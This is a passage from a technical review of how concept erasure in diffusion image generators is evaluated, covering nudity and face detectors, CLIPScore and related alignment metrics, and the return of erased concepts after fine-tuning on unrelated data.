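Celebrities are one of the five domains in *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods. The natural detector for a celebrity is a face recogniser. It locates a face, converts it into a vector and compares it with vectors from reference photographs of the person. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the image counts as a match. A loose threshold accepts lookalikes, which matters because a model may well replace an erased celebrity with someone of similar age and appearance.

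A face recogniser can also report no match because erasure or fine-tuning has distorted the face so badly that the program can't detect it. The image then looks like a successful erasure, so the tester should count images with no detectable face separately.

### Unsafe content

NudeNet, the standard detector for nudity, finds exposed body parts in an image and gives each a class and a score. The tester has to choose a score threshold and the classes that count as nudity. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 for tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for tests on FLUX, to match earlier papers on each model. *GEM* (2026) also uses 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false positives. Detection rates from papers with different thresholds aren't comparable.

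The choice of which classes to count as nudity can matter even more. *ScaleErasure* (2026) lists NudeNet's detections by body part for an autoregressive image generator, before and after erasure. Of the original model's 1,042 detections, 485 were armpits. UCE reduced the total across all nine classes to 646, a fall of 38%, but without armpits, bellies and feet, the total rose from 331 to 358. The choice hardly matters for ESD-u, because both totals fell by about 72%.

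Some papers count body parts and others count images. *TEA* (2026) reports the percentage fall in detected body parts compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4, so an image with three detections counts three times. Gandikota and colleagues reported the change in the number of images with a detection, so the same image counts once.

NudeNet also makes many errors at any setting. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) measured its accuracy at 75% to 78% on three sets of images. Even on images selected for obvious nudity, it missed 21% of the body parts in one set of real images, 25% in another and 12% in generated images. *VisualErase* (2026) found false positives. In one test of the paper's own erasure method, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, but a stricter check for recognisable anatomy flagged none. The stricter check favours precision, so it may miss some true cases,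 and it also makes the paper's method look much better.

Q16 covers a wider range of content. It uses CLIP, which places images and texts in the same vector space, to compare each image with two learned vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested Q16, NudeNet and six other classifiers on about 10,000 images they had labelled by hand. Q16's F1 score was 0.784 for shocking images and 0.648 for violence, but only 0.483 for self-harm and 0.475 for harassment. Its weak results for some categories make it a poor general measure of harm.

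*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well safety survives harmless fine-tuning, cites this evidence as the reason for replacing Q16 with LLaVA-Guard. LLaVA-Guard is a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, and is trained to classify images by a written safety policy. The evidence is more mixed than this decision suggests. Q16 covered more categories than any other conventional classifier that Qu and colleagues tested, and it scored 0.533 on hateful images, compared with 0.423 for GPT-4V, the best model overall. They tested the general-purpose LLaVA model but not LLaVA-Guard, and LLaVA scored below Q16 on violence and far below it on hate.

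More recent results give another reason for caution about Q16. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* compared it with a vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL, on the same images from 60 self-harm prompts. SAFREE, which acts during generation without changing the weights, reduced the share of images that Q16 flagged from 82% to 22%, but the share that Qwen3-VL labelled as full violations rose from 55% to 62%. The two detectors differ in strictness, but that doesn't easily explain why one shows a large improvement and the other none. GEM still used Q16 in 2026 to measure the erasure of gore.

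### Vision-language judges and human raters

A vision-language judge receives an image and a written question, such as "Does this image show a golf ball?", and answers in words. It needs no list of classes and no training for each new concept, so it is convenient for copyrighted characters and other concepts that are not in ImageNet. GEM uses Gemini 2.5 Flash for these concepts.

The wording of the question affects a model's answer. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V only to classify each image as safe or unsafe, its F1 score was 0.61. Adding definitions of the unsafe categories raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to disregard its own definition raised it to 0.71. GPT-4V is now an old model, but a tester using a newer one should still choose the wording before the experiment begins and publish it.

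A judge can also use more than two labels. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses Qwen3-VL to label each image as not relevant, safe, partial or full. For nudity, "not relevant" means that no person appears. This label matters because NudeNet counts a picture of random noise as safe. On one set of 79 prompts, RECE, a method built on UCE, produced no full violations, but 46% of its images contained no person, which a detection rate alone would not show.

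The same paper compares Qwen3-VL with 20 human annotators on 328 images. With "safe" and "partial" merged into one label, Qwen3-VL agreed with the human majority on 82.6% of images, ranging from 93% for sexual content to 70% for harassment. Most of its errors were false reports of full violations. It found 32 of the 34 images that people labelled as full violations, but it gave that label to 85 images in all, so its precision was only 38%. A tester who used this label to measure recovery would have reported a rate of 26%, compared with 10% from the human labels.

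Changing the detector can also change which method scores better. On a set of 1,000 nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 42.5% of images from Example-Based Spatial Guidance, the method the paper proposes, and 12.5% from a rival that combines SAFREE with another safeguard. Qwen3-VL labelled 15.4% and 18.6% of the images, respectively, as full violations. NudeNet may be wrong about swimwear, as the paper argues, but a developer who chooses the detector after seeing the results can choose one that favours a particular method. The paper reports both sets of figures, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on the detector.

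Researchers usually check detectors against human raters, but raters disagree too. In UnsafeBench, three of the paper's authors labelled the images, and their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People should agree far more often about golf balls than about hateful or shocking content. For an art style, the tester may need raters who know the painter's work.

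People can also assess things that a yes-or-no detector can't, such as whether a restored object is convincing or badly deformed. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) used the same rating scheme for people and GPT-5 on seven kinds of concept, including objects, styles and celebrities. Both sets of ratings showed the same trend, which supports using a model to compare erasure methods when human ratings would cost too much. The model's estimate of how often a concept returns can still differ from people's.

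### What detector errors do to a recovery result

To check their combination of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, Alam and colleagues had three annotators label 250 images from five categories as safe or unsafe, then compared the majority vote for each image with the automatic label.

| Category | Safe images wrongly flagged | Unsafe images missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutality | 8% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Blood | 7% | 12% | 0.89 |
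| Weapons | 10% | 8% | 0.88 |
| Nudity | 12% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Violence | 14% | 17% | 0.82 |
| Average | 10% | 11% | 0.87 |

These are good results for such material, but Alam and colleagues didn't run Q16 on the same 250 images, so the check can't show how much they gained by replacing Q16.

Even error rates this low can distort a recovery result. If the true rate of unsafe images is $p$, the false positive rate $\alpha$ and the false negative rate $\beta$, the measured rate $q$ is on average

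$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.11$, a model that never produces unsafe images still gets a measured rate of 10%. Suppose the detectors flag 12% of images after erasure and 30% after fine-tuning. The corrected rates are about 2.5% and 25%, a tenfold increase, although the measured rate rose only 2.5-fold. The 2.5% estimate is very uncertain, though. If half of the 250 images were safe, the false positive rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, so a measured 12% is also compatible with a true rate of zero.

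Constant errors of this kind cancel out in normalised recovery. Subtracting one rate from another removes the offset $\alpha$, and the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This is an advantage over raw rates, but it holds only if the detector has the same error rates on the original, erased and fine-tuned models.

That condition often fails. Alam and colleagues gave the model erased with SalUn a harm score of only 0.2 out of 100, which could not happen if the detectors wrongly flagged a tenth of its safe images. The safe images in the human check were probably harder to classify. Fine-tuning can also change the detectors' errors. Qu and colleagues took unsafe photographs that NudeNet, Q16 and a third classifier had correctly flagged and used Stable Diffusion to make them look increasingly like oil paintings, discarding any whose content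 had changed. The classifiers generally missed more of them as the painted look grew stronger. If someone fine-tunes an erased model on paintings, its detection rate may stay low because the detector no longer recognises content that has come back.

A check on 250 images from one stage of the experiment therefore doesn't show that the detector is accurate at the other stages. The tester should have people label a random sample of images from each model before and after fine-tuning, including images that the detector didn't flag, and estimate the detector's error rates separately for each sample. For golf balls, one person could label 200 images per model in an afternoon.

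## What do image-text alignment scores measure?

A concept detector works well for golf balls but is less useful for judging a painter's style or checking whether a model still follows ordinary prompts. For these purposes, researchers often use an image-text alignment score, which is an automatic estimate of how well an image matches a text. The best known is CLIPScore.

### From two embeddings to CLIPScore

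CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector (an embedding). Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose vectors have 512 numbers. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(v,c) = \frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert} .$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

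CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. In a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_j)}},$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. A matching loss compares each caption with all the images. Training therefore raises the cosine of each true pair relative to the mismatched pairs. If every cosine in the batch rose by the same amount, the change would cancel between numerator and denominator, and the loss would stay the same. The differences between cosines matter, and their absolute level means little. A good match may have a cosine of only 0.3.

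Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and most of their values lay between about 0 and 0.4. To make the numbers easier to read, they stretched them:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),\,0) .$$

Other researchers report the raw cosine or multiply it by 100, so the same image may score 0.30, 30 or 0.75. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out that the largest possible CLIPScore is 2.5. Scores rarely pass 1, however, because the cosines are at most about 0.4.

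Readers can't tell from the name CLIPScore which version a paper used. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes it simply as the cosine. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) also uses the cosine but computes it with a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14. Hessel and colleagues chose the factor 2.5 for ViT-B/32 alone and warn that other CLIP models may have a different range. Readers therefore need to know both the formula and the CLIP model before they compare scores from two papers.

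Normalised recovery avoids part of this problem, because a constant factor such as 2.5 or 100 cancels out if the tester used the same factor and the same CLIP model at every stage.

### Two readings of a rising score

A rise in CLIPScore during fine-tuning can be bad news or good news, depending on the prompts.

| Prompts | Effect of a successful erasure | Meaning of a rise during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
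| Name the target, such as "a golf ball on grass" | The score falls | The target is probably returning |
| Don't involve the target, such as "a red bicycle by a wall" | The score stays the same | The model follows ordinary prompts better |

On unrelated prompts, a high score shows that the model is still useful. A developer wants a low score on target prompts and a high score on unrelated ones, so an average over both doesn't show whether either goal is met. If the score on target prompts rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while the score on an equal number of unrelated prompts falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the average stays at 0.25, although the concept has returned and the model has become worse on unrelated prompts.

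Some prompts are related to the erased concept but don't mention it. If the target is nudity, for example, an overly broad erasure may also damage images for the prompt "a man", or images of people in general. A high score on such a prompt is a good result if a detector also finds no nudity in the image.

Even on a target prompt, the alignment score can rise without the erased concept returning. The score for "a golf ball on grass" can go up because the grass looks better. To check, the tester can score the same images against "a golf ball" and "a tennis ball". If only the "golf ball" score rises, the golf ball is the likely reason. Saha and colleagues used CLIP similarly when they turned it into a classifier.

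Studies of erasure under fine-tuning mostly use plain CLIP similarity as their alignment score. Liu and Zhang applied it to prompts that name an erased style, where a rise suggests that the style has returned, and reported no other alignment score. Alam and colleagues include a CLIP score in their SPQR benchmark.

### What CLIPScore misses

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions for a given image, and it did that well. One test used 32,000 images from FOIL, a dataset that pairs correct captions with copies containing one plausible but wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time.

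CLIPScore does much worse when a caption has the right words in the wrong order. CLIP gives similar vectors to "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Lin and colleagues tested this on Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two images and two captions built from the same words. A score passes an item only if it matches both captions to the right images and both images to the right captions. People pass 85.5% of the items, random guessing passes 16.7%, and CLIPScore passes 7.8%. CLIPScore can fall below chance because it barely changes with word order, so one of the two images tends to get the higher score with both captions, which fails the item.

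CLIPScore is also weak at counting. Ghosh and colleagues asked people whether generated images showed the requested number of objects. CLIPScore matched their answers 22 percentage points less often than a method based on object detection did, even with the best cut-off for CLIPScore on that task.

These two weaknesses matter little when checking whether a model generates golf balls again, since that depends on the presence of one object. They do matter for measuring retained usefulness, because an erased model may start to mix up which object is red and which is blue with hardly any change in its CLIPScore.

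Long prompts cause trouble for recovery tests too, because CLIP compresses the whole text into one vector. Suppose a prompt names $k$ unrelated things, each of which adds a perpendicular vector of equal length to the text vector. If the image shows all of them except one, the cosine is

$$\frac{k-1}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{k-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}},$$

compared with 1 for a complete image. Leaving out one thing lowers the cosine by 29% when $k=2$, by 11% when $k=5$ and by 5% when $k=10$. Real CLIP vectors are much less tidy than this, so the calculation only illustrates why the return of one concept may hardly show in the score for a long prompt. Hessel and colleagues' noun test doesn't rule the problem out, because it used short captions and recorded only which one scored higher. Short test prompts, or scoring against the target's name alone, reduce the risk.

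CLIPScore can also miss errors that come from a text encoder it shares with the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads its prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. If that encoder gives two different prompts nearly the same vectors, the generator will tend to draw the same picture for both, and a CLIPScore computed with the same encoder will rate the picture about equally well for both, even if it fits only one of them. The overlap is only partial, since the U-Net receives a vector for every token while CLIPScore uses one vector for the whole text. This argument is based on how the models are built, and measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment.

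AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, so a tester who scores images with the erased model's encoder would be comparing them with an altered text vector. The scoring model should be an untouched copy of CLIP, preferably a different version from the one inside the generator.

### Other alignment scores

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, uses a model that answers questions about images. It puts the prompt into a fixed question and takes the probability of the answer "yes":

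$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid i,\ \text{"Does this figure show '}t\text{'?"}),$$

where $i$ is the image and $t$ the text. The model reads the words together with the image, so it can check who is eating whom. On Winoground, VQAScore passes 46.0% of the items with Lin and colleagues' own model, CLIP-FlanT5, and 29.8% with LLaVA-1.5, an open model from another team. That is far above CLIPScore and still far below people.

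*TIFA* (2023) breaks the prompt into questions and scores the image by the share answered correctly. A language model writes the questions and their expected answers, and a second model answers them from the image. The published benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. For "a golf ball beside a teacup", there might be separate questions about the ball, the cup and their positions. If "golf ball" is the erased concept, a recovery test could track the answer about the ball through fine-tuning and use the other answers to check whether the rest of the image still matches the prompt.

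The method depends on good questions and accurate answers. Lin and colleagues found that a successor to TIFA sometimes generated nonsensical questions for complicated prompts, and that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A model that biased could report that an erased golf ball is present even before any fine-tuning. Using the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself helps, because the probability can still be lower for an image without the ball when the model answers "yes" either way.

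Ghosh and colleagues' GenEval benchmark runs an object detector on the image and checks the result against the prompt. Its 553 prompts follow simple templates in six groups: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and two objects with different colours. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is correct, and when it fails, the program reports what was wrong. In a study of 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time and CLIPScore 80%, while two annotators agreed with each other 88%. CLIPScore matched the annotators slightly better on single objects and colours, and GenEval matched them better on the four harder tasks.

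GenEval has limits as a recovery test. Its detector recognises only the 80 object classes of MS-COCO, which include "sports ball" but not golf ball or church, and it makes more mistakes on clip art and other simple drawings. GenEval also uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify colours, so the circularity described above still partly applies. Researchers in this field mainly use GenEval to measure how erasure affects a model's ability to generate everything other than the erased concept.

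Some of the newest systems score close to the maximum on GenEval. *RAISE* (2026), which refines an image repeatedly to fit the prompt, reports an overall score of 0.94 and passes every two-object prompt. Most erasure studies use much weaker generators, which score well below the maximum.

ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are preference models, made by further training CLIP or a similar model on people's ratings of generated images. They predict which image people will like and, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, combine beauty, realism and fit to the prompt in one number. They are a poor choice for detecting recovery because an attractive image of a meadow may outscore a clumsy image of a golf ball. They are more useful for detecting that fine-tuning has made the images uglier.

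Lin and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments on several sets of generated images. The table shows the chance, in per cent, that an image people accepted as a match scores higher than one they rejected, where random scoring would give 50.

| Score | What it computes | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Cosine of image and text vectors | 49.1 | 60.6 | 63.7 |
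| HPSv2 | Predicted preference | 63.1 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | Predicted preference | 72.3 | 64.3 | 61.5 |
| ImageReward | Predicted preference | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 |
| TIFA | Share of questions answered correctly | 73.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| VQAScore (LLaVA-1.5) | Probability of "yes" | 82.2 | 70.6 | 79.4 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | Probability of "yes" | 85.3 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

CLIPScore performs no better than chance on DrawBench, which seems to conflict with its 80% agreement in the GenEval study. The GenEval study set a separate cut-off for each type of prompt, which may partly explain the gap. CLIP's cosine similarities are higher for some texts than for others, and separate cut-offs remove much of that difference. A recovery test also reduces the effect of this difference if it tracks each prompt's score through fine-tuning instead of comparing different prompts.

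Lin and colleagues were testing their own method, but VQAScore also comes first with LLaVA-1.5, which they didn't build. The age of the results is a bigger concern. Image generators have changed a great deal since 2024, and researchers now also use general multimodal language models as judges, the subject of *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025). The table also has no results for images from erased or fine-tuned models, which can fail in unusual ways. A tester who wants to rely on VQAScore for such images should first check it against human ratings of a few hundred of them.

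### The return of erased styles

Liu and Zhang erased five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ESD and UCE in separate tests. In each test, they measured the CLIP similarity between generated images and descriptions such as "a Van Gogh-style painting" for both the original model and the erased one. The table gives the results.

| Style | Original (ESD test) | ESD, erased | ESD, reversed objective | ESD, DreamBooth | Original (UCE test) | UCE, erased | UCE, reversed objective | UCE, DreamBooth |
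|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | 0.296 | 0.170 | 0.284 | 0.470 | 0.249 | 0.153 | 0.256 | 0.618 |
| Van Gogh | 0.189 | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.492 | 0.189 | 0.109 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Rembrandt | 0.186 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.870 | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.248 |
| Warhol | 0.196 | 0.096 | 0.198 | 0.526 | 0.198 | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.252 |
| Caravaggio | 0.226 | 0.099 | 0.231 | 0.971 | 0.233 | 0.085 | 0.219 | 0.884 |
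| Average | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 0.666 | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.459 |

Liu and Zhang report the first two UCE averages as 0.245 and 0.115, but the rows in their table average 0.211 and 0.100. The original model's score for Picasso also differs between the two tests, at 0.296 in one and 0.249 in the other, and they don't explain why. That difference of 0.047 is more than a third of the drop that ESD caused for Picasso, so small changes in this table deserve little weight.

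Training with the reversed ESD objective gave the clearest result, bringing all five ESD-erased styles back to within 0.012 of their original scores. Normalised recovery, calculated from the average scores, was 0.98. This fits the object results, where the same training also restored almost everything ESD had removed.

The DreamBooth scores are much harder to believe. The average for ESD rose from 0.093 to 0.666, three times the original model's score, and the score for Caravaggio reached 0.971. Normalised recovery would be about 4.5. Liu and Zhang take this to mean that the restored model outperforms the original because DreamBooth trains on example images. But Hessel and colleagues' raw cosines rarely went above 0.4, even for good captions of real photographs, so by that standard a genuine Caravaggio wouldn't score 0.971 against a short description of his style.

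Liu and Zhang state neither their CLIP model nor their scale, so this explanation is inference. Perhaps the DreamBooth scores are on Hessel and colleagues' stretched scale and the rest are raw cosines. Dividing by 2.5 turns Caravaggio's 0.971 into 0.388 and the ESD average into 0.266, both ordinary values. If so, the ESD styles still came back on average, though Picasso, at 0.188, recovered very little.

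The same correction would change the conclusion for UCE. Van Gogh's score after DreamBooth would be 0.117, barely above the 0.109 after erasure, and Rembrandt's would be 0.099, below its erased score. However, three of the five UCE scores after DreamBooth lie between 0.248 and 0.293 as printed and already look like raw cosines, so a single change of scale doesn't explain the column well.

Overfitting could also raise the score somewhat, because a model that trains for too long on DreamBooth's few example images starts to copy them. But a copy can score no higher than the real painting, so overfitting alone can't produce a text-image cosine of 0.97. It could produce that value if the scores actually came from comparing generated images with the training images, because two nearly identical images have a cosine close to 1. The scores could also be probabilities from a CLIP classifier, which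 can go up to 1. Neither explanation fits Liu and Zhang's description of their method.

Scoring real Caravaggio paintings against the same text would show how high the score can be expected to go, and scoring paintings by other artists would show how much of it comes from the word "painting". The second comparison matters in any style test because some of the erased scores are so low that the model may have stopped producing paintings altogether. Training on any paintings could then raise the score for "a Van Gogh-style painting". Until someone repeats the DreamBooth measurement with these comparisons, the evidence that styles return comes mainly from the reversed objective.

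### What erasure does to the rest of the picture

Alignment scores also show whether an erased model still follows prompts unrelated to the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this for 16 methods that remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They didn't fine-tune the models after erasure, so their results describe the starting point of a recovery test.

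They measured erasure as the share of 200 nudity-related prompts on which the model no longer produced nudity. They measured usefulness with CLIP similarity on neutral prompts and two tests of composition, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, the second of which covers eight skills. Composition is the ability to combine objects, colours, numbers and positions as the prompt asks. The table shows some of their results, with losses and gains relative to the original model.

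| Method | Erasure success | CLIP similarity | T2I-CompBench++ average | GenEval, two objects | FID (original 17.87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0% | −1.7% | +0.4% | −7.9% | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −2.4% | +1.2% | −23.7% | 18.24 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.4% | −10.5% | −31.7% | 17.96 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −4.6% | 0.0% | −2.2% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −5.1% | −2.8% | Not reported | 18.49 |
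| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −23.4% | −36.6% | −43.2% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −18.7% | −48.2% | −89.9% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −43.3% | −83.7% | −99.3% | 73.11 |

CLIP similarity can change little even when a model gets much worse at drawing two requested objects together. UCE lowered the model's CLIP similarity by 2.4% but its two-object accuracy by 23.7%. The two figures come from different prompts, and the percentages aren't directly comparable because even a useless image has a CLIP similarity above zero. EraseDiff's model fails nearly every two-object prompt and still has a CLIP similarity of 0.140, compared with 0.247 for the original model. If 0.140 is taken as the floor, UCE lost 0.006 out of a usable range of 0.107, or about 6%, which is still far less than 23.7%.

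FID misses even more because it compares collections of images without using the prompts. AdvUnlearn raised FID only from 17.87 to 18.48, while its composition score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by more than a third. Komaei Koma and colleagues saw the AdvUnlearn model leave out the first object in prompts that named several.

Averages over many skills can also hide damage. UCE's small gain on T2I-CompBench++ combines a 15.8% rise for shapes with a 21.6% fall for positions in the picture. But some of the large percentages reflect changes in very few images. UCE's score on GenEval's position prompts fell by 38.5%, but the published rates are consistent with a drop from 13 correct images out of 400 to 8, which could easily be chance. The two-object result is less likely to be chance, since it is consistent with a drop from 139 correct images out of 396 to 106.

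In Komaei Koma and colleagues' data, strong erasure tended to come with worse composition, but there were important exceptions to what they conclude is a consistent trade-off. ACE removed nudity on 99.5% of the prompts and kept its average composition score, although it lost 31% on positions. ResAlign-u, a version of a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, reached 100% erasure and lost only 2.8% on T2I-CompBench++. MACE did worse than either in both erasure (89.5%) and composition (a 16.6% loss). Damage to composition therefore seems to depend a good deal on the method, and developers may be able to avoid much of it.

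The protocol for golf balls should therefore include a composition test before fine-tuning, on both the undefended and defended models. If the tester measures composition only after fine-tuning, damage from erasure will look like damage from fine-tuning. GenEval's two-object prompts suit this test because they take little compute to run and are sensitive to this kind of loss, but the tester should remove any that mention a sports ball.

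## Does fine-tuning on harmless data bring concepts back?

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 took models with a concept erased, trained them on pictures that didn't show that concept, and found that it often came back. The rates range from almost zero to almost complete return. All three studies call their training data harmless or unrelated, but it ranged from things closely related to the erased concept to cartoon creatures.

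### Concept resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three of them on version 2.1. The seven include ESD, UCE and SalUn. They also include SDD, which fine-tunes the model away from a concept much as ESD does, and MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with LoRA training. The erased concepts were celebrities (up to 100 at once), everyday objects (up to five at once), the character Iron Man and unsafe content.

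They then fine-tuned each erased model for 1,000 steps, using LoRA for most erasure methods and updating all the weights for UCE. For erased celebrities, the training set was 250 generated pictures of ten other famous people. For erased objects, it was 40 pictures of eight other things, such as a trout, a bee, a rose and an oak tree. For Iron Man, they used other fictional characters, and for unsafe content, they used prompts whose images Q16 had never flagged.

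A score from 0 to 1 measures how readily the model generates the target before and after fine-tuning. For celebrities, the score comes from a face recogniser. The table gives the results for version 2.1.

| Target | Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | ESD | 0.291 | 0.929 |
| Celebrities | SDD | 0.804 | 0.934 |
| Celebrities | UCE | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Iron Man | ESD | 0.000 | 0.000 |
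| Iron Man | SDD | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Iron Man | UCE | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unsafe content | ESD | 0.155 | 0.780 |
| Unsafe content | UCE | 0.652 | 0.715 |

SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to generate images. UCE removed little unsafe content to begin with, so little could return, and the method looks very stable. Its results on celebrities are more impressive, because the score reached only 0.003 even after Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 people and then fine-tuned all the weights.

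Erasing more concepts with ESD sharply increased how often they returned, but the other six methods showed no such effect. Concepts also returned more often with more training images or more fine-tuning steps, though a small amount of either was enough to bring some back. Ten celebrities erased with MACE reappeared in 12% of generated images after only 20 steps on 250 training images, and in 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 training images.

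The choice of weights to edit also mattered. For ESD, editing only the cross-attention layers reduced the concept's return almost as much as editing all the weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the target's name directly onto a broader concept, such as "a person", whereas MACE edits the words around the name.

In nearly all of these tests, the prompt asks for the erased concept. A user who never asks for it is much less likely to see it. Over 2,000 prompts for other objects, fine-tuning introduced an erased object into fewer than 1% of images for every method, and into none for three of the seven methods. In one case, a car appeared in response to "A photo of an airplane".

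### A linear model of the return

To explain why harmless training affects an erased concept at all, Suriyakumar and colleagues replace the denoising network with a single matrix $W$. A training image is a vector $x_0$, and adding random noise $\epsilon$ gives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ close to 1 means little noise. The model estimates the noise as $Wx_t$, and training minimises the average of $\lVert Wx_t-\epsilon\rVert^2$.

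The erased concept is a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, a set of directions in image space. Erasure is complete when $P_\mathcal{C}W=0$, where $P_\mathcal{C}$ projects onto those directions. The model's noise estimate then has no component along them.

Fine-tuning then produces gradients, which tell the optimiser how to change the weights. They span a second subspace, $\mathcal{S}$. The overlap between the two is

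$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S}),$$

the smallest eigenvalue of the combined projection. It has to be taken within $\mathcal{S}$, because over the whole space it is zero whenever $\mathcal{C}$ is smaller than the whole space. If $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are two lines at an angle $\theta$, then $\gamma=\cos^2\theta$.

The first result is a lower bound on how hard fine-tuning pushes the weights in the erased directions:

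$$\lVert P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma} .$$

The second concerns how far the weights move in response, which depends on curvature, meaning how steeply the loss bends as the weights change. Where the loss is nearly flat, the weights travel further before it stops falling. For one step of the best length along the gradient,

$$\lVert P_\mathcal{C}\Delta W\rVert \ge \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\alpha_t)},$$

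where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images within $\mathcal{C}$. (The paper's proposition has an extra factor of 2 here, which its proof doesn't support.)

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the erased concept is the horizontal axis, the fine-tuning direction lies at 60° to it, and $\alpha_t=0.75$. Then $\gamma=0.25$ and $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}=0.5$, so the gradient along the erased axis is at least $2\times0.5\times0.5=0.5$. This bound falls to 0.17 at 80° and to zero at 90°. How far the weights move also depends on $\lambda$, the variance of the fine-tuning images along the erased axis. At 60°, the weights move by at least $0.25/3.25\approx0.08$ when $\lambda=4$, and by at least $0.25/0.325\approx0.77$ when $\lambda=0.1$, a bound about ten times as large.

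These are only lower bounds, and the exact gradient along the erased axis is easy to calculate. The full gradient is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = 2\bigl(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noised images. Since $W$ has no component along the erased axis, the first term vanishes there, and the second leaves a gradient of size $2\times0.5=1$. That is the value at 60°, at 80° and at 90°. The added noise points in every direction, including the erased one, so training pushes the model to estimate it there whatever the images show. In this model, then, overlap with the fine-tuning data isn't what starts the change.

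A large change in the weights also doesn't necessarily mean the concept has returned. With $\lambda=0.1$, the model learns to treat most of what lies along the erased axis as noise and remove it, which would tend to keep the concept out of the generated image.

The theory therefore supports only the claim that further training disturbs an erased direction even when the data are unrelated to it, which is weaker than its bounds suggest. Experiments are needed to determine whether related data do more harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the analysis extends to nonlinear networks such as the U-Net.

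### Ten concepts in sequence

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a concept erased and fine-tuned them on ten other concepts, one after another. For models with "golf ball" erased, the ten were golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. For models with Van Gogh erased, they were other kinds of painting, from "vivid and expressive landscape" and Fauvism to Cubism and Surrealism.

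The researchers used GPT-4o to propose the concepts and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to generate 50 images of each. Pictures of golf clubs and tees tend to include golf balls, so they prompted the generator to leave the balls out and then screened the images with a classifier. They trained each model on one concept at a time, for eight epochs each.

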